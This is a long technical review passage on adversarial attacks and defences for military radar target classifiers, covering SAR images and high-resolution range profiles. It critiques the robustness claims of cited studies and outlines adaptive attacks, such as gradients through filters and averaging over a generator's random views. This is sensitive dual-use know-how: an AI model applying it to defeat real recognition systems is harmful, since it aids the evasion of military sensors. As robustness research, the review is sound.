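The comparison between SVA and ordinary PGD is unfair because SVA was allowed much larger perturbations. Even at the largest budget, PGD could change each pixel by only 1.3/255 to 1.4/255, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. SVA's L2 limit was about 7.5 times the largest L2 norm PGD could reach. Some of the difference between the two attacks after filtering must therefore come from perturbation size.

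The results for PGD on a few pixels show that shape matters too. On the 88 × 88 images, this attack could change 96 pixels by any amount, which allows an L2 length of up to 9.8, compared with 3.58 for SVA. It fooled the networks 80.4% of the time without a filter, but the median filter almost eliminated it. The filter keeps only the middle value of each neighbourhood, so it discards a few extreme values however large they are. A perturbation that adds the same amount to the whole neighbourhood passes through, because it raises the middle value by exactly that amount. SVA's blotches are closer to this case.

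A despeckling filter is therefore likely to stop an attacker who uses faint, fine-grained changes and doesn't know about the filter. The filter itself causes few errors on these images, since only 0.2% of those attacked on a few pixels were misclassified after median filtering. But all 1,000 images were ones that every network had classified correctly beforehand, and the filter could cause more errors on harder images.

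An attacker who knows about the filter can compute gradients through it. For a median filter, the gradient goes to whichever pixel supplied the middle value. The neural networks surveyed in *Deep Learning Methods For Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Despeckling* (2020) can generally pass gradients too. The attack would favour changes that survive filtering, similar to SVA's. Filtering might still make adversarial training easier, because the classifier would have fewer kinds of pattern to resist, but Peng and colleagues did not combine the two.

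### How the background gives away the vehicle type

A change to the background can mislead a network only if the network uses the background, and MSTAR backgrounds contain plenty of information about the target class. Shaya set a central square of every training and test image to zero and trained ConvNeXt-Small, a modern network, on what was left. Accuracy was 74.9% with a 64 × 64 square removed from the 128 × 128 images, and 73.3% with a 96 × 96 square removed, which left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. Guessing would give 10%. Many of the adversarial training experiments use only the central 88 × 88 pixels, which exclude this frame, but the small difference between the two results suggests that the ground nearer the vehicle is just as informative.

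The vehicle alone is also enough for accurate classification. A network trained on only the central 64 × 64 pixels reached 98.5% accuracy, compared with 99.1% for the full image. These experiments show that the background contains enough information to classify the target, but not how much an ordinary network relies on it when the image also includes the vehicle.

Studies of networks trained on full images address that question more directly. According to Shaya's review, Belloni and colleagues found that a trained network's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when they removed the clutter from test images, and to 27% when they removed the vehicle. The first drop may overstate how much the network relied on clutter, because it had never seen images with the ground missing. When Geng and colleagues replaced the clutter instead of removing it, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

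Li and colleagues estimated how much the vehicle (T), its shadow (S) and the clutter (C) each contribute to the network's score for the correct type. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. If v is the score when only certain regions are visible, the clutter's contribution is:

⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

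Each bracket is the gain from adding the clutter to some set of visible regions, and the weights average over every order in which the regions could appear. Random noise fills the hidden regions. Across eight networks with test accuracies of 93% to 98%, clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total. The clutter share was 36% for AConvNet and 38% for ResNet50, both common in adversarial training experiments. As with Belloni and colleagues' test, filling regions with noise creates images unlike the training data, so the exact shares are uncertain.

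Li and colleagues traced part of the effect to brightness. The ratio of the vehicle's average amplitude to that of the clutter differs between vehicle types in nearly the same way in the training and test sets, so a network can gain some accuracy by measuring how dark the clutter is. To remove this clue, they multiplied the clutter in each image by a random factor so that the ratio fell between 11 and 14 dB. For example, if the original ratio was 16 dB and the random draw was 12 dB, the clutter became 1.58 times as bright. The networks then relied less on clutter, but those with many weights still used its texture.

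This rescaling changes the level of the whole background by a random number of decibels. An adversarial version would choose the clutter level that raises the loss most, which would take very little computation because there is only one number to search over.

### SRAW and robustness that comes from the background

Zhang and colleagues designed SRAW, the warping attack from January 2026, to exploit this reliance on the background. It adjusts 18 numbers, the horizontal and vertical shifts of nine control points, and lets the outer eight points move farther than the central one. A point's influence varies with distance r as r²·ln r, a formula that describes how a thin metal plate bends. At each step, the attack averages the gradients from several warped copies of the image and combines this average with the gradients from earlier steps.

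SRAW fooled eight undefended networks 78.62% of the time on average, compared with 74.11% for the best of the other eight attacks. Zhang and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30.09 dB, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 8/255. That is no larger than in many PGD tests, but the warp does not limit how much any single pixel can change.

Zhang and colleagues call this weakness "negative robustness", meaning that a network can appear robust because it relies on the background. Suppose, for illustration, that the vehicle adds 4 points to the score for the correct type and the grass adds 3. If an attack confined to the vehicle changes its contribution to −2, the total is still +1, so the network answers correctly and is counted as robust. But in a field where the grass contributes −5, the total is −1 without any attack, and the network fails.

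By the same reasoning, a network that relies on the background should be easier to fool when the attacker can change the whole image, because a perturbation of 8/255 is much larger relative to dark ground than to a bright vehicle. This kind of false robustness should therefore mainly affect tests in which the attacker can alter only the vehicle, including by placing adversarial scatterers on it.

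The experiments support this account only indirectly. Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier studies of clutter and on a heat map in which the network's attention falls mostly on the background. They varied the limits on the central and outer points and found that looser limits generally made the attack more successful, but they don't report warping the background alone. Moving the outer points also distorts the vehicle's shadow. At MSTAR's test angle of 15°, a vehicle 2.3 metres tall casts a shadow about 40 pixels long, and much of it would fall outside the central third of a 128-pixel image. Shaya cites a study in which a network reached 77.0% from shadows alone, so the shadow is relevant to classification.

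Peng and colleagues offer some contrary evidence. Their scatterers were least effective when the search started in the background, which suggests that a bright spot on the grass affects the classifier less than one on the vehicle or in its shadow. The two findings are compatible, because a network might be insensitive to bright spots on the grass and still use the grass's texture.

The SRAW study's random split of MSTAR probably strengthens the background's influence. Zhang and colleagues trained on three quarters of the images and tested on the rest, so many test images have a near-duplicate in the training set, with the same vehicle on the same ground from almost the same direction. The usual split at least separates the two sets by depression angle.

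SRAW again did better than the other eight attacks on the adversarially trained ResNet. Its success rate was 19 points lower than on the undefended network, while PGD's was 31 points lower. Training on pixel changes therefore gave some protection against warping, but less than against PGD. The study gives neither the training budget nor the defended network's clean accuracy, so it is unclear what was given up for this protection. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail much as a filter does, lowered PGD's success rate by 33 points, to 46.24%, but SRAW's by only 3, to 78.60%. A smooth warp mostly survives such processing, as SVA does.

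### Background reliance after adversarial training

Adversarial training might reduce a network's reliance on the background. During training at 8/255, the attack can rewrite the texture of dark grass in every image while barely changing the vehicle's brightest points. The grass then becomes an unreliable clue, so training would favor features of the vehicle. If so, part of the clean accuracy that networks lose in adversarial training on MSTAR may have come from the background. No published study seems to have tested this by swapping the backgrounds of the test images and comparing ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

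A learned filter may not have the same effect. *Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering*, the 2026 defence that reconstructs images from their scattering points, aims to remove information irrelevant to the vehicle's type. On MSTAR the background helps predict the type, so using the labels alone does not train such a filter to remove it, although the emphasis on scattering points may do so.

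Ignoring the background would also only partly help a classifier cope with new surroundings. Shaya trained networks on the simple scenes in ATRNet-STAR, the larger successor to MSTAR, and tested them in cluttered ones. Accuracy in the cluttered scenes was 22.8% with the full image and 30.8% with only the vehicle visible. On images from the training scenes, both were above 94%.

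## Adversarial training on high-resolution range profiles

Many radars have no time to form an image, so they identify a target from a high-resolution range profile (HRRP), a plot of echo strength against distance along the line of sight. There is much less published evidence on adversarial training for profiles than for images. *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks* (Shen, Chen and Zhong, 2026) reports the most specific result, from combining adversarial training with two other defences. The combination cut the success rate of attacks to 9.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points, but the abstract gives no perturbation budget. The budget matters even more for profiles than for images, because the usual 8/255 can amount to a quarter of a profile's energy.

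### From a pulse to a profile

The radar sends a pulse that covers a band of frequencies and records the strength and phase of the echo at each frequency. A computer then makes the profile in three steps.

1. Multiply the echo's spectrum by the complex conjugate of the pulse's spectrum. This step, called matched filtering, removes the phase pattern of the pulse itself.
2. Apply an inverse Fourier transform, which turns the M frequency values R(m) into values for M range cells.
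3. Take the magnitude of each cell.

*Large Language Models Can Achieve Explainable and Training-Free One-shot HRRP ATR* (2025) gives step 2 as:

x(k) = (1/√M) · Σ R(m) · exp(j2πmk/M), summed over the frequencies m

The width of a range cell is c/(2B), as on the range axis of a SAR image. A bandwidth of 1 GHz gives cells 0.15 metres wide, so a vehicle seven metres long spans about 47 cells when seen from the front. From the side, the same vehicle might be 3.5 metres deep and span about 23 cells.

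Each cell of a range profile adds up all the echoes from one distance, wherever their sources lie across the line of sight. A profile loses everything an image would show along its cross-range axis, so two different vehicles can produce similar profiles. In *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*, Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026) converted MSTAR images into 128-cell profiles by undoing the transform along the cross-range axis and combining the amplitudes. The best of their three networks identified 90.3% of the test profiles, while ordinary networks identify about 99% of the images. Their random split probably made the test easier than the usual one, since it put nearly identical views in both the training and test sets.

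### Sensitivity to angle, distance and strength

*Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a review of attacks and defences, lists three ways in which a profile can change while the target stays the same. The first is a change of aspect, the angle from which the radar sees the target. When a seven-metre vehicle is seen from the side, reflectors at its two ends are at the same distance from the radar, so their echoes fall in one range cell. If the vehicle turns by 1.2°, one end is 0.15 metres closer than the other and the echoes move into different cells. A much smaller turn can change the profile through interference. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a turn of 0.06° is enough to switch the two echoes from reinforcing each other to cancelling.

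Shifts and changes in strength are easier to correct than changes in aspect. A target that moves 15 cm farther away shifts its whole profile by one cell. If it moves to twice the distance, its echo has a sixteenth of the power and a quarter of the amplitude. Engineers usually align and rescale the profiles before classifying them, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing* (2020) describes as standard.

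Giving the network the aspect angle improves its accuracy. On the MSTAR profiles, it raised the accuracy of Brient and colleagues' best network from 90.3% to 96.2%. They also tested measured profiles of ships, using a tracking filter to estimate the angle from the ship's movement, with a typical error of a few degrees. Most of the gain remained when they used sequences of profiles, but they suspect that on one of the two ship sets the networks partly learned which angles were common for which ship.

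Because range profiles depend on the target's aspect, adversarial training needs examples from many angles. *Conditional Generative Models for High-Resolution Range Profiles* (2026) notes that researchers often fill the gaps in small radar datasets with synthetic profiles. The dependence on aspect also makes attacks harder, because a change computed for one profile may no longer work after the target turns by a fraction of a degree.

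### Why 8/255 means something else on a profile

Suppose that a profile has 256 cells and unit energy, meaning that the squares of its values add up to 1. A change of 8/255 in every cell then has an energy of:

256 · (8/255)² = 0.252

A typical cell in the profile has a value of 1/√256, or 0.0625, and the perturbation budget lets an attacker change it by half. Changing every cell by this much gives a perturbation with a quarter of the profile's energy. For a hypothetical image with a typical pixel value of 0.2, the same budget allows a perturbation with only 2.5% of the image's energy.

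The share also depends on the length of the profile, even if the extra cells are empty.

| Cells | Energy of the change at 8/255 | Target energy relative to the change |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 13% | 9 dB |
| 256 | 25% | 6 dB |
| 1,024 | 101% | 0 dB |

Padding a profile with zeros from 256 to 1,024 cells adds no information about the target but quadruples the energy of the allowed change. Even before padding, 82% of the change can lie outside a vehicle that spans 47 cells.

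Some teams may instead scale the strongest cell to 1. A disturbance of 8/255 is then much smaller, at 30 dB below the peak. A robust accuracy "at 8/255" therefore means little for a profile unless the paper also gives the scaling and the number of cells.

A limit on relative energy would avoid both problems:

‖δ‖² ≤ ρ · ‖x‖²

This is an ordinary L2 budget that grows with the strength of the profile. With ρ = 0.01, the change has at most 1% of the target's energy. Spread evenly over 256 cells, the largest allowed change is 1.6/255 per cell. The limit can also be related to the received signal, because the Fourier transform in step 2 preserves energy. A disturbance with 1% of the matched-filtered echo's energy has 1% of the complex profile's energy, and taking magnitudes cannot make the change larger.

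An attacker has less of an advantage on range profiles than on SAR images. By the weighted-sum argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, a chosen pattern is about 16 times as effective as random noise of the same size on a profile of 256 cells, and about 88 times as effective on an image of 7,744 pixels. An equally harmful change to a profile therefore has to be larger relative to the noise, which may make it easier to notice.

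An energy limit doesn't restrict which cells an attacker can change. An attacker who puts the whole 0.252 into one empty cell creates a false peak of 0.5, about as high as a strong scattering center. Rescaling to unit energy then lowers every other cell by 10.6%, so a cell at 0.3 drops by 8/255. Training on changes of at most 8/255 per cell includes no such peak. On SAR images, PGD training gave AConvNet almost no protection against added scatterers, and I expect the same on profiles.

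### Attacks since 2019

The first attack on a profile classifier that Gao and colleagues list is *Robust Attack on Deep Learning Based Radar HRRP Target Recognition*, by Yuan, Wan and Chen (2019). They adapted FGSM so that the perturbation still worked when its position and strength were slightly off, which addresses two of the three sensitivities. In one example, a network classified an An-26 transport aircraft as a Yak-42 airliner. Wan's 2020 doctoral thesis presented a single perturbation that works on many profiles. In the same year, Huang, Chen and colleagues tested four attacks on profiles derived from MSTAR, with and without access to the network.

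All of these attacks change every range cell, including empty ones. Du, Cong and colleagues (2022) instead changed only a few cells where the network was most vulnerable, and described the attack as a form of deceptive jamming. Gao and colleagues consider it easier to carry out physically than the earlier attacks, but note that it leaves out the effect of the target's changing aspect. They also doubt that an attacker could obtain the classifier or see its outputs, and without such access, finding a harmful change is slow and succeeds less often. More recent work has moved on to raw signals. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) concerns attacks on networks that recognize types of jamming.

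In July 2023, Gao and colleagues wrote that nobody had proposed a defence for range profiles. They suggested borrowing from speech recognition, which also works with one-dimensional signals, and disturbing or compressing the input before classifying it. The first defence by adversarial training appeared within a month.

### Adding a contrastive loss

*A Contrastive-Based Adversarial Training Algorithm for HRRP Target Recognition* (2023), published in *IEEE Geoscience and Remote Sensing Letters*, adds an N-pair loss to adversarial training. Like the contrastive methods for SAR images, it acts on the network's representation of the input. The usual form of the loss takes one profile with representation f, a second profile of the same type with representation f⁺, and one profile from each of the other types, with representations fᵢ:

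L = log( 1 + Σ exp(f·fᵢ − f·f⁺) ), summed over the other types i

Suppose there are three aircraft types, f·f⁺ is 5, and the other two products are both 2. The loss is then 0.1. If an attack lowers f·f⁺ to 2 and raises one of the others to 5, the loss rises to 3.1. Training reduces this loss by moving the attacked profile back towards its own type and away from all the others at once.

Ordinary adversarial training only requires the network to classify each altered profile correctly. Because profiles of one aircraft differ so much between angles, the network may learn many small, separate regions for each type, with a boundary near every one. Pulling the profiles of a type together, as this method does, could merge these regions and move the boundaries farther away. This fits the method's stated aim of balancing the representations and smoothing the decision boundary. But forcing very different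 views into one cluster could also discard detail that the network needs, which would lower clean accuracy.

According to the abstract, the method defends better than traditional adversarial training. The abstract does not specify the dataset, network, attack or attack budget, and it includes no accuracies, so readers cannot judge from it how much the method improves robustness or reduces clean accuracy. It also does not specify whether the attacks used the defended network's gradients or were generated on another network, as in the 2021 comparison on MSTAR.

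### Three defences in a chain

Shen and colleagues work at the Shanghai Electro-Mechanical Engineering Institute and a national laboratory for target recognition in Changsha. Their paper appeared in March 2026 in the journal *Air & Space Defense*, on a site run by Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They used 6,000 measured profiles of three types of air target and a small convolutional network, and attacked it with FGSM, PGD and examples transferred from another network. Their defence has three parts:

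- Fast adversarial training, which uses one-step attacks.
- A denoising autoencoder, a network that compresses each incoming profile and reconstructs a cleaner version for the classifier.
- An anomaly detector after the classifier, which flags suspicious inputs.

The complete chain cut the success rate of attacks to 9.2% and increased the time per profile by less than 20%. Clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points, much less than the 11 points a ResNet18 lost on MSTAR with plain adversarial training. However, three target types are easier to tell apart than ten, and the attack budget may have been small.

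The abstract doesn't give the attack success rate before the defence, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It also doesn't link the 9.2% to a particular attack. If the figure is an average, it could come from success rates of 2% for FGSM, 2% for transferred examples and 23.6% for PGD, or from three rates near 9%. Sampling error is a smaller concern. If a fifth of the profiles served as the test set, the 9.2% would be uncertain by about ±1.6 points, or somewhat more if many profiles came from the same flights.

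Such an uneven result is plausible because the first part of the chain is the riskiest. Wu and Liu (2024) describe fast adversarial training as far less robust than training with many-step attacks and prone to catastrophic overfitting. A separate PGD result would show whether this overfitting occurred here.

Flagged profiles make the figure even harder to interpret. If an attack misleads the classifier on 30% of the profiles and the detector catches seven in ten of those errors, the attack's success rate is 9%, although the classifier is right only 70% of the time. Detection is still useful because a radar can discard a flagged profile and take another almost immediately, but if the disturbance continues, the radar may never identify the target. The detector will also flag some unaltered profiles, and without the false-alarm rate it is unclear whether the 2.1 points include them.

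The abstract's most important omission is whether the attacks targeted all three parts of the system. If PGD was computed on the classifier alone, the autoencoder may have removed the perturbation simply because the attacker did not account for it. An adaptive attack would compute gradients through the autoencoder and keep the perturbation below the detector's threshold. The abstract does not mention such an attack, so the 9.2% is best read as a lower bound on the success rate of an attacker who knows the defence.

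The denoising stage has been tested only against random disturbances. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust high resolution range profile recognition method for radar targets*, built denoising layers into a profile classifier and reached 96.14% accuracy with noise as strong as the signal. That noise has about four times the energy of the largest change that an 8/255 limit allows on a 256-cell profile. However, an attacker can search for smaller changes that the denoising stage does not remove.

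### Recognition under jamming

Jamming disturbs a profile far more than an adversarial example does, but three recent studies report high accuracy under jamming. Two are from Tsinghua University. *Robust Radar HRRP Recognition under Non-uniform Jamming* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers noise in part of the radar's band, and *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers jammers that send back pieces of the radar's own pulse. The third, *JointHRRP-Net* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses profiles that each contain one to four kinds of jamming. All three teams simulated the jamming, even where they measured the aircraft. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

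| Study | Aircraft | New method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | 6 types, simulated | 85.3 | 78.3 |
| Sun and colleagues, new jamming settings | 5 types, measured | 89.0 | 81.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 12 types, simulated | 94.0 | 86.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3 types, measured | 96.3 | 95.4 |

Zhao and colleagues measure jamming strength by the ratio of the target's energy to the jammer's, in decibels. On this scale, a change of 8/255 in each cell of a 256-cell profile with unit total energy is at +6 dB. Their tests on measured aircraft data ran from −5 to −15 dB, where the jamming had 3 to 32 times the energy of the target and roughly 13 to 125 times the energy of the adversarial change. Wang and colleagues' row in the table is for −50 dB, where the noise has 100,000 times the target's power.

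Such accuracies are possible because the distortion follows from the jammer's signal and leaves usable information behind. In the study of partial-band noise, the jammers covered 8 of the radar's 16 frequency bands, and a small added network learned to give those bands little weight and keep the other eight. Without a filter, the classifiers' accuracy fell to 16.7%, the level of guessing among six types. The exact size of the gain is doubtful. The table shows the learned filter beating a traditional one by 7 points for one type of network at −50 dB, but the paper's detailed counts of right and wrong answers imply a gap of nearly 15 points, more than it reports for that network at any strength of jamming.

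Repeated pulses leave a more regular trace. The radar first deletes the parts of the echo that the jammer has swamped, which leaves evenly spaced gaps in the spectrum. Sun and colleagues show that the profile then becomes a sum of shifted copies of the true profile y:

y′(t) ∝ Σ y(t − n/T) · sinc(nτ/T), summed over all whole numbers n

T is the spacing of the surviving pieces of the spectrum, τ is their width, and sinc(u) = sin(πu)/(πu). The copy with n = 0 is the true profile. If half of the spectrum survives, the nearest false copies have 64% of the true profile's amplitude.

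Because the parts deleted by the radar are known, Sun and colleagues delete the same parts from the echo of an imaginary single point and give the network the resulting pattern of copies as a second input. On jamming settings absent from training, removing this input lowered accuracy on the measured aircraft from 89.0% to 85.3%, and removing a contrastive loss as well lowered it to 81.9%. On settings used in training, all versions scored between 96% and 98%. The test on new settings may be easier than it looks, because they were apparently applied to all the aircraft profiles, including those used in training with other settings.

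No comparable second input exists for an adversarial example, whose form depends on the weights of the network and not on a process that the radar can reconstruct. The training differs in the same way. Where adversarial training uses the worst change within the budget, training for jamming uses an average over signals j drawn at random from a jamming model:

minimize over θ: E[ L(θ, x + j, y) ]

Zhao and colleagues draw new mixtures of target, jamming and noise on every pass through the data, and train the network to separate the target from the jamming. This prepares the network for the average mixture. A rare combination that it handles badly barely affects the average, but an attacker would look for that combination. High accuracy under jamming is therefore no evidence that the network resists adversarial examples, even those with a hundredth of the jamming's energy.

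The two approaches could be combined by searching, during training, for the jamming settings that raise the loss most. A jamming model has only a few settings, so the search would take little computation, and every training example would still be a signal that the jamming model can produce. None of the three studies tried this.

### Private data and a public alternative

Researchers can't yet compare the two adversarial training methods with each other, or with the attacks they are meant to stop. Three of the four attacks that Gao and colleagues list used profiles of the same three aircraft, while Shen and colleagues do not name their targets in the abstract. The jamming studies use other sets of aircraft, and those that state their bandwidth use 320 to 800 MHz, which gives range cells of 0.47 to 0.19 metres. Accuracy on three aircraft types at coarse resolution has no fixed relation to accuracy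 on twelve types at finer resolution.

Studies also use different networks. *MFN Decomposition and Related Metrics for High-Resolution Range Profiles Generative Models* (2026) describes the same obstacle in research on artificial profiles, where teams can't compare their results because they judge them with different classifiers.

Private data weakens claims of robustness more than claims of ordinary accuracy. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, and other researchers lower it by attacking the same defence more strongly. On MSTAR, anyone who doubts a result can retrain the network on the public images and attack it themselves. When the range profiles are private and the weights unpublished, only the defence's developers can attack it, so a figure such as 9.2% is likely to remain uncorrected even if it is wrong.

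Researchers could test adversarial training on range profiles made from the MSTAR images. Brient and colleagues describe their conversion procedure as reproducible and have released some of their data and code. With the usual split by depression angle, the procedure would give 2,747 training and 2,425 test profiles of ten vehicle types. Researchers could train one network normally, one with PGD and one with PGD and the N-pair loss, and attack each directly with energy limits of 1%, 5% and 25%. A further attack confined to a few cells would show whether any protection extends to false peaks. The profiles have only 128 cells, so the experiment should take less computation than it would on images.

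## Voting over noisy or synthesized views at test time

Unlike adversarial training, which changes the classifier's weights, some defences leave the weights unchanged and process each new image before or during classification. The main recent example for SAR is Brignac and colleagues' semantic smoothing (2026). A generative model redraws the vehicle from ten random viewing angles, the classifier labels each redrawn image, and the system outputs the most common label. On MSTAR, it kept 94.2% accuracy under a PGD attack that reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to zero. But the attack did not account for the generative model, and comparable defences for photographs lost much of their robustness against attacks that did.

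### Randomized smoothing and its certificate

The idea of voting over random versions of an image comes from randomized smoothing. Given a classifier f, the smoothed classifier g returns the type that f gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image:

g(x) = the type c with the highest P( f(x + η) = c )

Here η is random noise with standard deviation σ at every pixel. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an L2 length below R can alter the answer of g:

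R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

p_A is the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. The result is a certificate, meaning a guarantee against every attack within the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Accuracy under PGD is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower limit.

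The proof rests on overlap. An attacker who changes the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and most of the shifted cloud still covers the original one. In the worst case the boundary of f is a flat surface at right angles to the shift, and the probability of the right answer falls to:

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

If σ is 0.25 and f labels 90% of the noisy copies of a T72 correctly and the other 10% as a T62, then R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. A change of length 0.2 can lower the T72 share to 68% at worst, so T72 still wins the vote. A change longer than 0.32 could lower the share below half.

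An implementation estimates the probabilities from samples and uses a lower confidence bound for p_A. If 100 noisy copies all receive the same label, p_A is at least 0.970 with 95% confidence, which limits R to about 1.9σ.

Smoothing is useful only if the classifier can recognize very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with Gaussian noise. On ImageNet photographs, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 was right on 67% of clean images and certifiably right on 49% for changes of length up to 0.5. At a length of 3, the best certified accuracy was 12%. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that ordinary pretrained classifiers do poorly under such noise, and that the alternative to noise training is to put a denoiser in front of the classifier. The certificate still holds because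 the theorem assumes nothing about the classifier f, so the denoiser can be treated as part of it.

Most of the attacks on MSTAR change the image by more than these certificates cover. A change of 8/255 in every pixel of a 128 × 128 image has a length of 4.0, and the single scatterers that Peng and colleagues simulated averaged about 2.9. With p_A at 0.99, certifying changes of those lengths would require noise with standard deviations of about 1.7 and 1.2, respectively. Because pixel values run from 0 to 1, that much noise would hide nearly all of the vehicle.

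### Redrawing the vehicle from other angles

Brignac and colleagues object that Gaussian noise produces images no radar would record. They vary the viewing angle instead, since a vehicle's radar image changes with angle anyway. Their generator adapts GeNVS, a model that makes new views of photographed objects, and the defence works like this:

1. Take the image, which an attacker may have altered, together with the azimuth and elevation from which the radar saw the vehicle.
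2. Use one network to turn the image into a three-dimensional grid of features.
3. Draw a new azimuth and elevation at random from those in the training data.
4. Trace rays through the grid from the new direction, which gives a rough feature image.
5. Start from pure noise and let a diffusion model, a network that removes noise in small steps, produce a SAR image that fits the feature image and the new angle.
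6. Classify the result, repeat steps 3 to 5 for the other views, and take the most common answer.

The reasoning is that an attacker fits an adversarial pattern to particular pixels. The new image keeps none of those pixels, so the pattern should disappear while the vehicle remains identifiable.

This version of smoothing has no certificate. Gaussian noise protects the classifier by masking the attacker's change, which a random viewing angle does not do. A small change to the input could distort the feature grid in step 2, and the error would carry into all ten views. Adding Gaussian noise before step 2 would fix this in principle. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows f to be random, so the generator and classifier together could serve as f. The generator would have to work from noisy images, which Brignac and colleagues did not test.

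### Results on MSTAR

The attacks were FGSM, PGD, and two that add scatterers, OTSA and SMGAA. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The noise columns are for randomized smoothing with 100 noisy copies.

| Attack | Undefended | Noise, σ = 0.002 | Noise, σ = 0.01 | One view | Five views | Ten views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00 | 99.45 | 28.91 | 85.09 | 92.36 | 94.72 |
| PGD, 0.001 | 44.04 | 59.63 | 24.06 | 82.90 | 90.90 | 95.45 |
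| PGD, 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.91 | 82.36 | 91.81 | 94.18 |
| OTSA, one scatterer | 59.19 | 62.91 | 14.18 | 82.45 | 87.45 | 90.90 |
| OTSA, three scatterers | 30.51 | 27.64 | 7.09 | 75.27 | 84.54 | 85.63 |
| SMGAA, one scatterer | 53.94 | 60.27 | 12.18 | 81.45 | 86.00 | 91.63 |

Most of the protection comes from redrawing the target. Under the stronger PGD attack, a single synthesized view raises accuracy from 0 to 82%, and voting over nine more views adds 12 points. Voting helps less than it would if errors were independent across views. Ten independent answers that are each right 85% of the time would give a correct majority about 99% of the time. The measured accuracy on clean images is 94.72%, evidently because the generator misdraws some vehicles from nearly every angle.

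The pixel budgets are very small. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the largest budget of 0.005 is about 1.3/255, a sixth of the 8/255 used in *ARMOR*. The smallest is a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image, so rounding each pixel to the nearest level would erase the attack.

Brignac and colleagues conclude that semantic smoothing improves clean accuracy from 90.00% to 94.72%, but the 90.00% figure is doubtful. Adding noise with a standard deviation of half a grey level appears to raise clean accuracy to 99.45%, and noise that small can hardly help a classifier. The stated test set is 500 images, 50 of each type, but most of the percentages fit 550 images (94.72% is 521 of 550, and matches no whole number out of 500). The undefended results under attack fit 495 images, or nine types of 55 images each, so one vehicle type may have been missing from the undefended test. If the classifier's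 real clean accuracy is near 99%, semantic smoothing lowers it by about five points.

Brignac and colleagues do not state which images they used to train the generator, or whether any were also in the test set. A generator trained on test images could partly reproduce them from memory. Even with no shared images, the task would be easy, because the usual MSTAR training and test sets show the same ten physical vehicles. To draw a vehicle from a new angle, the generator must in effect classify it as one of the ten, so an attacker can try to mislead the generator too.

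Redrawing also takes far more computation than adding noise. *GeoDiff-SAR* (2026) describes a different generator of SAR views that needs about 13 seconds per image on one graphics card. At that speed, ten views would take over two minutes, and ten views each of the standard 2,425 test images would take three and a half days. Adversarial training requires extra computation only once, before the classifier goes into use.

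### An unfair test of noise smoothing

The noise columns are weak evidence about randomized smoothing as Cohen and colleagues designed it, because Brignac and colleagues describe their classifier only as pretrained and mention no training with noise. Its clean accuracy falls to 28.91% at σ = 0.01 and to 20.00% at σ = 0.02. The smallest noise level in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results is more than ten times as large as either of these σ values.

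This classifier also seems unusually fragile. When Peng and colleagues added noise of 0.01 to images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, their eight ordinary networks still classified about 81% of them correctly. The two teams may have scaled their pixels differently, but training with noise would probably have improved the baseline substantially.

At σ = 0.002, the noise has the opposite problem and is too weak to change the classifier's answers. Under FGSM at 0.001, accuracy is 63.45% with one noisy copy and 62.91% with ten, which suggests that the copies get nearly identical answers. The certified radius would be tiny at either noise level. With σ = 0.01 and 100 copies in full agreement, it is at most 0.019, while PGD at 0.005 can change a 128 × 128 image by an L2 distance of up to 0.64.

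### Attacks that ignore the generator

Brignac and colleagues compute each attack against the pretrained classifier, then pass the altered image through the generator. PGD therefore has full access to the classifier but no information about the system that produces the final answer. Against that system, it works like a transferred attack. As is typical of transferred attacks, accuracy barely changes with a larger budget. With ten views, accuracy under FGSM is 94.72%, 95.81% and 94.36% as the budget grows fivefold. Brignac and colleagues leave adaptive white-box attacks to future work.

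Even without such knowledge, placing three scatterers with OTSA makes the ten-view system misclassify 50 more of the 550 images than it does without an attack. The generator presumably redraws some of the added reflections as parts of the vehicle.

An adaptive attack has to cope with randomness, because a change fitted to one random view may fail on the next. Athalye and colleagues solve this by attacking the average. Their method, expectation over transformation, uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Against semantic smoothing, each step would use:

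(1/K) · Σ ∇ₓ L( f(G(x′, tₖ, zₖ)), y ), summed over K random draws

G is the generator, tₖ a random viewing angle and zₖ the random noise from which the diffusion model starts. The attacker generates K views of the current image x′, computes the classifier's loss on each, backpropagates each loss through the generator to the pixels, and averages the gradients. The attacker then applies the usual PGD step and projection. The parts of the gradient that depend on one particular draw tend to cancel in the average, leaving a direction that increases the loss on most views at once.

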